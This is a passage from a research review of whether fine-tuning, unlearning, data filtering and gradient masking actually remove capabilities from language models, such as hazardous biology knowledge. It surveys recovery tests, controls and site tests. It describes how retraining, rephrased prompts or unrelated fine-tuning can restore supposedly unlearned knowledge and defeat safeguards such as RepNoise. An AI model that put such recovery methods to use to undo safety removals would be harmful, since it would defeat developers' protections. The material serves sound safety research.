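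The other result comes from a stress test of the method. Deeb and Roger froze the upper half of a model's layers and trained the rest on invented birth years until the model got 98% right. They then froze the lower half and ran gradient difference on the upper half, so unlearning could not change the weights that had been trained on the facts. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The facts were recoverable even though they were random and came from fine-tuning. Recovery seems to depend on whether unlearning reaches the weights that hold the facts, and it may reach them more easily when the model learned the facts late. One could test this by putting the invented birth years into the pretraining data and then running gradient difference on them.

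A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the capability was removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then fail to unlock the others. Recovery also depends on how much effort goes into retraining. They tested a model protected by RepNoise, a technique designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. After a long search over learning rates and training times, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected original.

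### Models that never learned the material

Splitting the material this way works for unrelated facts but not for a connected subject such as biology, where researchers have to measure how fast the model relearns. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. It is hard to judge whether that is fast without comparing it with control models that never learned the material.

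O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no harm to unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

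The contrast with 16 steps is too large to be explained by differences between the experiments. But O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the relevant four-option test, so a model with the knowledge scores only about 25 points higher than one that guesses. The filtered models could also use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights but leaves the general ability to read and apply a text.

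In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned and filtered models under the same retraining. They also tested a third approach, selective gradient masking, which sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training starts. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology.

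Training then treats the articles in three ways. Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved part of the network. A tenth of the other articles pass through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. The remaining articles update all the weights as usual. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, ablating the part where they made the capability develop.

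To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The last column shows the values from the savings formula, with the strictly filtered model as the control that never learned the capability.

| Model | Steps to match | Biology tokens (millions) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 | 0.86 |
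| Weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 | 85 | 0.07 |
| Strict filter (also no medicine, chemistry or environment) | 350 | 92 | 0 |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 | 0 |

The unlearned model kept most of its head start in relearning biology. The masked model had trained on the biology articles, but it relearned the subject as slowly as a model that had never seen them. This is the clearest example of a network acquiring a capability and then fully losing it, and it required planning from the first step of pretraining.

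The two filtered models show how precise the relearning test is. The weakly filtered one relearned slightly faster, presumably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology. So even "never learned" is a matter of degree, and if a fine-tuned model's relearning time is within about a tenth of the control's, the capability is as close to gone as this test can measure.

Masking had left the model slightly worse on general text, and a generally weaker model might also relearn slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose initial training they had stopped early, when they matched the masked model's general performance. Late in retraining, the masked model's loss curve merged with that of the weakly filtered model, so part of masking's apparent advantage may come from weakening the model overall. All these results are for loss in a small network,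 and the researchers caution that loss may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

Step counts from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because a step can contain very different numbers of tokens. Each step contained 260,000 biology tokens for Shilov and colleagues and about 30,000 for O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained for 29 times as many steps (10,000 versus 350) but on only about three times as many biology tokens (300 million versus 92 million). Also, one test ended when the model had caught up, while the other ended at a fixed limit.

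Masking is much less effective when a model already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model into removable experts, which are sub-networks that process only some of the tokens. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the target test after the researchers removed those experts. Masking keeps new material out of the original weights but doesn't remove knowledge already in them. The researchers got the lowest score by adding two more mechanisms, one that makes the original experts forget and one that steers the target text to the new experts. When they dropped either mechanism, the score was 66 to 70%.

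### A window for recovery

Ordinary fine-tuning might still move a capability closer to "gone" as it continues. That happened with French in Luo and colleagues' model, but hardly at all with the biographies. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) saved more closely spaced checkpoints throughout supervised fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning from many of them.

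The main task was a card game in which the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. In both training stages, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test for transfer, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

For an 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model, reinforcement learning restored some of the lost transfer only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. The full scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, which the table averages over three stretches of supervised fine-tuning, show a similar window.

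| Starting checkpoint | Training rule, before reinforcement learning (%) | Changed rule, before (%) | Changed rule, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | 20–32 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 400–1,100 | 32–57 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| 1,200–1,600 | 61–68 | 15.1 | 9.6 |

Each score comes from only 234 hands, so a change of 3 points is about seven hands. The pattern across checkpoints is better evidence than any single score, because reinforcement learning raised the score at all eight checkpoints in the middle stretch and lowered it at all eight outside it. The best score after reinforcement learning, 19.7%, only equalled what checkpoint 100 had scored without it. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning restores an earlier ability and rarely adds a new one.

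Reinforcement learning also recovered some lost performance on broader tests, but only from some checkpoints. Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on worked reasoning examples, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before this training, it averaged 58.2% on four tests of other abilities, including truthfulness and following instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 50.5% to 52.7% at checkpoint 600 and from 49.6% to 50.8% at checkpoint 1,400. It barely changed the average at checkpoints 200 and 1,800, and lowered it from 48.5% to 46.5% at checkpoint 2,400.

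The experiment can't establish that the ability was gone by the late checkpoints. Before reinforcement learning, the late Qwen checkpoints did as well under the changed rule as the middle ones. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score at checkpoints 100 to 300, where the model plainly had the ability. A recovery test that harms a model known to have a capability can't show that another model lacks it. Reinforcement learning alone can do considerable damage. After 400 steps on a Qwen model with no supervised stage, accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 34% to 15%.

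Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the reward signal. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successful and failed attempts, because it learns from the difference. They estimate that it worked for the LLaMA model when roughly 40 to 80% of the model's answers under the training rule were right. The Qwen results don't fit this range, since reinforcement learning helped at several checkpoints with accuracies of 32 to 35% and hurt at those with 61 to 68%.

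A little arithmetic shows what would have to be true for the explanation to hold anyway. The Qwen runs compared four attempts at each question. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of being right, the share of questions with both right and wrong attempts would be

1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴,

which is 79% at *p* = 0.33 and 83% at *p* = 0.62. The late checkpoints would have had just as much to learn from as the middle ones. The signal would dry up only if a late model gave nearly the same answer to a question every time. This may well have happened, because long supervised training tends to make a model's answers less varied.

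Jin and colleagues also restored some of the LLaMA model's transfer by turning the main directions of its late weight matrices back to where they had been at the best early checkpoint. This suggests that the shift in those directions helped cause the loss. But the procedure copies information from the early checkpoint, so it doesn't show that the late one still had the ability. A fairer test would be to give the late checkpoint brief supervised training on a few hands under the changed rule, score it on other hands, and compare it with a control that never learned the ability.

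For someone planning a training run, knowing that the window exists may matter more than knowing why. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that too much supervised training may be undesirable before reinforcement learning, and that early checkpoints can be better starting points. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved results outside the training domain, mostly within the first few passes through the data. One would expect such early gains if much of the ability was still there.

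### Equal scores, different durability

The middle and late Qwen checkpoints scored about the same under the changed rule but responded to the same further training in opposite ways. Two studies from 2026 looked for this effect by giving models an equal start and then training them on something else.

Sheikh compared the drilled model, which had practised the same mathematics solutions repeatedly, with the once-trained model. The harsh later training described earlier might seem unrealistic, so he also tried a single pass through 8,544 everyday instructions, at the learning rate of the mathematics training. The once-trained model went from 94.6% to 94.8%, while the drilled model fell from 95.4% to 86.0%.

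The drilled model was trained on fewer problems and with more repetition. To separate the two effects, Sheikh trained a third model on the same 579 problems equally often, but with a new correct solution each time. It went from 94.6% to 95.0%, so the repeated texts had caused the fragility. The effect had the same direction in every further run, but in the harsh test the drilled model's extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs and sets of problems.

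Five updates of retraining nearly closed the gap after the harsh test, so the use of the skill was more fragile there than the skill itself. A score that drops easily under later training is therefore not a sign that the capability is close to removal. It does show that a developer can deliver two models with the same score and only one will still work after a customer fine-tunes them.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them further on texts about music until the models stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part or all of the music texts. This early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music right after the music stage. But after the chemistry stage, models with more early exposure had a lower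 loss on music.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, which could explain their advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or in the music stage. Moving more of the texts into pretraining raised the loss on music right after the music stage but lowered it after the chemistry stage. A developer who chose the model with the lowest music loss right after the music stage would therefore have chosen the one whose loss rose most during the chemistry stage.

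This bears on the puzzle of the invented birth years, because the music data was the same whether the models learned it early or late. Learning it early made the knowledge more durable, which supports the idea that a model retains facts from pretraining more firmly than facts from fine-tuning. The support is indirect, since fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't target music the way unlearning targets birth years. The loss on music data also can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just stopped using it.

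Sheikh's best candidate for an internal warning sign at handover failed. The drilled model gave the original model's solutions about 10% less probability per token, which distinguished it from the once-trained model. But when most of that shift was produced without repetition, it did no harm. The surest check is still to fine-tune copies of the model, preferably on more than one kind of data, and test them. The drilled model scored 22.5% after twenty harsh updates on puzzles with bare answers, compared with 59.3% after everyday instructions.

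## Which measurements separate gradual relocation from early removal?

Suppose a model does an old task as well after fine-tuning as before, but ablation shows that the task now depends on a different component. The skill may have moved gradually from the old component to the new one. Or the first few updates may have destroyed the old component, and later training may have rebuilt the skill elsewhere. Distinguishing these cases requires checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, with measurements at each of the task score, whether the skill can be recovered, and which component the task depends on. Preferably, there would also be a second run that avoids any early drop in the score.

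### Four hypotheses and their predictions

Let M be the component that did the old task before fine-tuning, and N a component that may have taken it over. Four hypotheses cover most cases:

- Early removal followed by relearning: the first steps destroy what M held, and later training teaches it again, in M or elsewhere.
- Early suppression in place: M keeps working, but within the first steps the model stops using its result.
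- Gradual relocation: the work passes from M to N over much of the run.
- Gradual removal: M decays over much of the run, and nothing replaces it.

Relearning is possible only if the training data can teach the lost skill.

| Hypothesis | Score over the run | Retraining needed to recover | Effect of switching M off | Effect of switching N off | If the early drop is avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
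| Early removal, then relearning | Falls steeply, then climbs | Jumps to the never-learned control's level, then shrinks | Harmful at first; later only if M relearned the task | Harmful later, if N relearned the task | M keeps the task |
| Early suppression in place | Falls steeply; may or may not return | Little at every checkpoint | Harmful whenever the model shows the capability | None specific to the task | The score stays high; M keeps the task |
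| Gradual relocation | Stays flat or dips slightly | Little at every checkpoint | Less and less harmful | More and more harmful | The task moves anyway |
| Gradual removal | Declines slowly, unless the model gets better at using what remains | Rises towards the control's level | Less and less harmful, as less remains to lose | None specific to the task | The decline happens anyway |

One training run can fit several rows of the table, so it is safer to apply the table to one stretch of training at a time. Luo and colleagues' French model, for example, went through early suppression and then something close to gradual removal.

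### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company takes a model that can read Roman numerals and fine-tunes it for 400 steps to process invoices. Half of every batch consists of old numeral problems, so the model could relearn the skill if it lost it. A model that can't read numerals scores about 5% by guessing a few of the smallest ones. The control model, which never learned numerals, reaches 90% after 150 steps of training on numeral problems alone.

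| What happened | Measurement | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 50 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, then relearned in N | Score (%) | 96 | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| | Retraining steps to reach 90% | 0 | 150 | 128 | 0 |
| | Score with M off (%) | 5 | 5 | 39 | 94 |
| | Score with N off (%) | 95 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Moved gradually from M to N | Score (%) | 96 | 94 | 91 | 95 |
| | Retraining steps to reach 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
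| | Score with M off (%) | 5 | 9 | 48 | 94 |
| | Score with N off (%) | 95 | 93 | 52 | 6 |
| Suppressed in M | Score (%) | 96 | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| | Retraining steps to reach 90% | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| | Score with M off (%) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Score with N off (%) | 95 | 5 | 39 | 94 |

The model that lost and relearned the skill matches the one that moved it gradually on every measurement at steps 0 and 400. Someone who tested only those two checkpoints would correctly conclude that the skill had moved to N, but couldn't tell whether it had moved gradually or been lost and relearned.

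At step 5 the scores are 5% and 94%, which rules out an undisturbed gradual move in the model with the low score. The low score doesn't establish removal, because the model that only suppressed the skill has the same score at all four checkpoints. Retrained from step 5, the model that lost the skill needs 150 steps, as many as the control, so its savings are zero, while the model that suppressed it needs 3 steps, for savings of 0.98. By step 50, the model that lost the skill has trained on 45 more batches, which contain as many numeral problems as about 22 batches of retraining, so it then needs only 128 retraining steps.

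A gradual move can also come with an early drop in score. Suppose the model that moves the skill from M to N also starts writing its answers in the wrong format at step 5. Its score would also fall to 5%, and all three models could then have the same performance curve. Easy recovery at step 5 would rule out removal, and switching off M and N at steps 50 and 400 would reveal the move.

Ablation can't explain the two low scores at step 5, because a score of 5% can't fall much further. Researchers can instead patch M's output from step 5 into the original model. If the original still reads the numerals correctly, M still works. If it fails, M may be damaged, or its output may now be in a form that the original's later layers can't use.

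Finally, the company could repeat the run with a lower learning rate for the first ten steps. If the drop disappears and switching M off at step 400 now lowers the score to 5%, the early damage would have caused the move to N in the original run. If the drop disappears but N still takes over the task, the move did not depend on the drop.

### Flat curves and spare copies

A smooth curve doesn't rule out early removal of the original component either. Suppose M and N can both read numerals from the start, and the first five steps destroy M. The score stays at 96%, and no checkpoint needs retraining to recover the capability. Only ablation reveals the loss. Switching N off barely changes the score at step 0 but lowers it to 5% at step 5. Fine-tuning has removed one copy of the capability while the other still works, so it would be wrong to read the flat curve as a gradual handover from M to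 N.

Spare copies can also hide slow damage. If a network stores every fact in *k* copies, any one of which is enough, and fine-tuning destroys a random share *d* of the copies, the share of facts that survive is

1 − *d*ᵏ.

If a network stores three copies of each fact, destroying 20% of the copies leaves 99% of the facts, destroying 50% leaves 88%, and destroying 80% leaves 49%. The score barely changes at first and then drops quickly, even if the damage proceeds at a constant rate. Real networks probably don't store facts in such neat copies, but some have spare components, like the one in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*.

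### Preventing a loss and repairing it

Filling in the last column of the first table requires an intervention that changes only the beginning of training. Wang and colleagues' student run comes close, since it returned to ordinary training at step 70. Freezing layers or replaying old data throughout the run is less informative, because it may prevent both the early drop and the slow loss. Researchers also need to check whether the drop disappeared or only moved to a later step, as the Mandarin peak did with warm-up in one of the speech experiments.

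Failure to repair a finished model is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed a capability. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in the output embeddings, the weights that turn the final internal state into a score for each token. Changing one training setting prevented the drift. Editing out the part of the drift shared across tokens reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting in three settings. Editing earlier did not help, as the best recovery ranged from 1.7% to 2.5% over six checkpoints. Someone who had tried only the edits might have concluded that the old abilities were gone.

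Removing the shared part of the drift left forgetting almost unchanged, but removing the remainder made it 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The paper interprets this to mean that the remainder compensates for the drift and so protects the old abilities. This matters for site tests because it means a new component can be necessary for an old capability without having taken it over. In the numeral example, N might only correct a distortion in M's output, in which case switching off either N or M would lower the score.

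### Controls

The design needs the following controls:

- A never-learned model, given the same retraining. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time. For unrelated facts, the control has a simpler purpose: retraining on some facts must not raise a model's score on others if it never learned either set. For this purpose, old checkpoints can sometimes serve as a cheap substitute. Zheng and colleagues also ran their recovery test on checkpoints from pretraining, and the earliest of these would not yet have learned the biographies.
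- Several random seeds. Laubrock fine-tuned a model three times on randomly labelled examples of human and AI writing. The decision criterion, which is positive for a bias towards "human" and negative for a bias towards "AI", ranged from −1.10 to 2.33 across the three runs. Any one of them would have given a misleading picture of what the training does.
- Several prompts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rephrasing or five worked examples could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. Accuracy can grow that much only if it starts below 10%, which is worse than guessing on questions with four options. In Laubrock's experiments, placing the question before the text changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, when the average size of the effect was only 0.43.
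- Refitted probes at every checkpoint, alongside the frozen ones. Even a refitted probe reads only activations and can miss information in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although suitable prompts can still extract the information.
- A retraining budget fixed beforehand. This means choosing the target score, the learning rates and the maximum number of steps before seeing any results. Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the facts they were scoring. That suits a search for the strongest attack, but some of the gain may be luck, so the control must get the same search.
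- A comparison task for the site tests, as difficult for the model as the old one. When Laubrock exchanged layers, some hybrids scored outside the range of the two models they came from on authorship. On a set of factual statements they stayed within 0.08 of that range. But the models judged these statements well, while their authorship judgements were close to guessing, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock points out that a fair comparison would need another task on which the models are near guessing.

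Test prompts need particular care when the training data has a distinctive style, because the prompt can determine whether a loss appears. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training models on data in the student's own style and data in the teacher's style, with a different system-prompt tag for each. The models did worse at mathematics only when the prompt contained the teacher's tag. Testing with that tag alone would have made the loss look general, even though it was absent with the student's tag.

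This separation didn't always hold. When the researchers updated all the weights of Llama-70B instead of training small added matrices, its performance fell under both tags, and training on its own earlier responses did not fully restore it. The two Qwen models they tested the same way kept the separation and recovered. A result from one model and training method therefore may not apply to others.

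### What a smaller budget can establish

Scores at closely spaced checkpoints require the fewest resources to collect. On their own, they show when performance fell and give a lower bound on what the model retained. If researchers can add only one more measurement, a recovery test at the lowest-scoring checkpoint is usually the best choice, because it can distinguish removal from the other explanations.

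In the numeral example, retraining from four checkpoints in each of three runs, with a limit of 150 steps each time, would take at most 1,800 steps. The three fine-tuning runs take 1,200. Retraining the control three times adds at most 450 steps, in addition to the steps needed to pretrain it. Without a control, quick recovery is still evidence against removal if the retraining examples can't teach the answers on the test, but slow recovery is much harder to interpret.

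Site tests without retraining can show that a capability moved if the model displays it before and after the move. They can't show whether a model that scores 5% has lost the skill or stopped using it. A run that avoids the early drop can show that the drop wasn't necessary for the final loss, but not whether the model removed, suppressed or relocated the capability.

With only the original and final models, researchers can compare the components on which the capability depends and conclude that it moved, but not whether it moved gradually. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) aims to recover damaged abilities from just these two models, without retraining. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task it tested, performance collapsed on at least one benchmark. However, a repair that copies weights from the original may put back a capability that the final model had lost. A successful repair is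 stronger evidence that the final model kept the capability when the repair takes less information from the original.

With the final model alone, there is no way to tell when the capability was lost, or where in the network it used to be. Retention can still be tested in three ways:

- Retrain on some facts and score unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger do.
- Retrain on material from another subject, which can't teach the answers. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after unlearning.
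- Let the model try each problem many times. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed the gap between a fine-tuned Qwen model and the original on olympiad mathematics, but didn't close it.

A good result on any of these is evidence that the model kept at least part of the capability. If all three results are poor, removal is more likely but not certain. The model may also never have had the capability, and checking this requires an earlier checkpoint or a record of its scores.

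### How the main studies compare

Most of the studies had other aims, so the gaps in this table are not necessarily faults.

| Study | Dense early checkpoints | Recovery test | Site test | Path intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, every step from 1 to 10 in all nine runs | No retraining, only recovery within the same run | Layer exchange in both directions, scored on dialects and not on Mandarin | Yes, in three settings, with ordinary training from step 70 |
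| Zheng and colleagues | Partly; several measurements around the first 150 steps | Yes, from pretraining to the end of the new task | No patching or ablation; angles between weight changes and shifts in internal states | Frozen layers and replay, not limited to the early drop |
| Jain and colleagues | Accuracy curves over fine-tuning, without a close study of the first steps | Yes, after fine-tuning, with never-learned controls | Removal of neurons, and probes at each block of layers | None aimed at an early drop |
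| Laubrock | No, one checkpoint per stage of post-training | No retraining; up to 16 labelled examples in the prompt | Layer exchange, and patching by layer and position | None on the early steps; varied the training data |
| *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* | No curve over steps | Yes, on the student's own earlier responses, without a never-learned control | None inside the network; compared two prompt tags | Changed prompts and training data, not the early steps alone |
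| Deeb and Roger | No, models before and after unlearning | Yes, scored on unrelated facts, with a check that they were independent | No ablation; one test stored and unlearned facts in different layers | None |

Laubrock's labelled examples are a weaker recovery test because they leave the weights unchanged. With 16 examples, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The examples recovered some of the ability to judge authorship in both base and post-trained models, but the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base in all five comparisons.

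The two studies that looked most closely at an early collapse each lack evidence that the other provides. Zheng and colleagues showed that the model kept its knowledge of the biographies, but they didn't switch off or patch components to find out which ones supplied the answers at each checkpoint. Doing so before the new task, after 150 steps and at the end would show whether the same components still retrieved the facts. Because the facts are arbitrary, the model couldn't have relearned them from the new data. If different components retrieved them later, either training transferred that ability from the original components or the different ones already had it.

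Wang and colleagues have the checkpoints and the path intervention, but they have not measured how much retraining it takes to recover the capability. They could retrain the checkpoints from the peak of the collapse on a small set of Mandarin recordings, test them on other Mandarin recordings, and repeat the layer exchange with Mandarin as the test. A never-learned control would be the hardest to add because it would need a language model trained to use the same speech encoder without any Mandarin.
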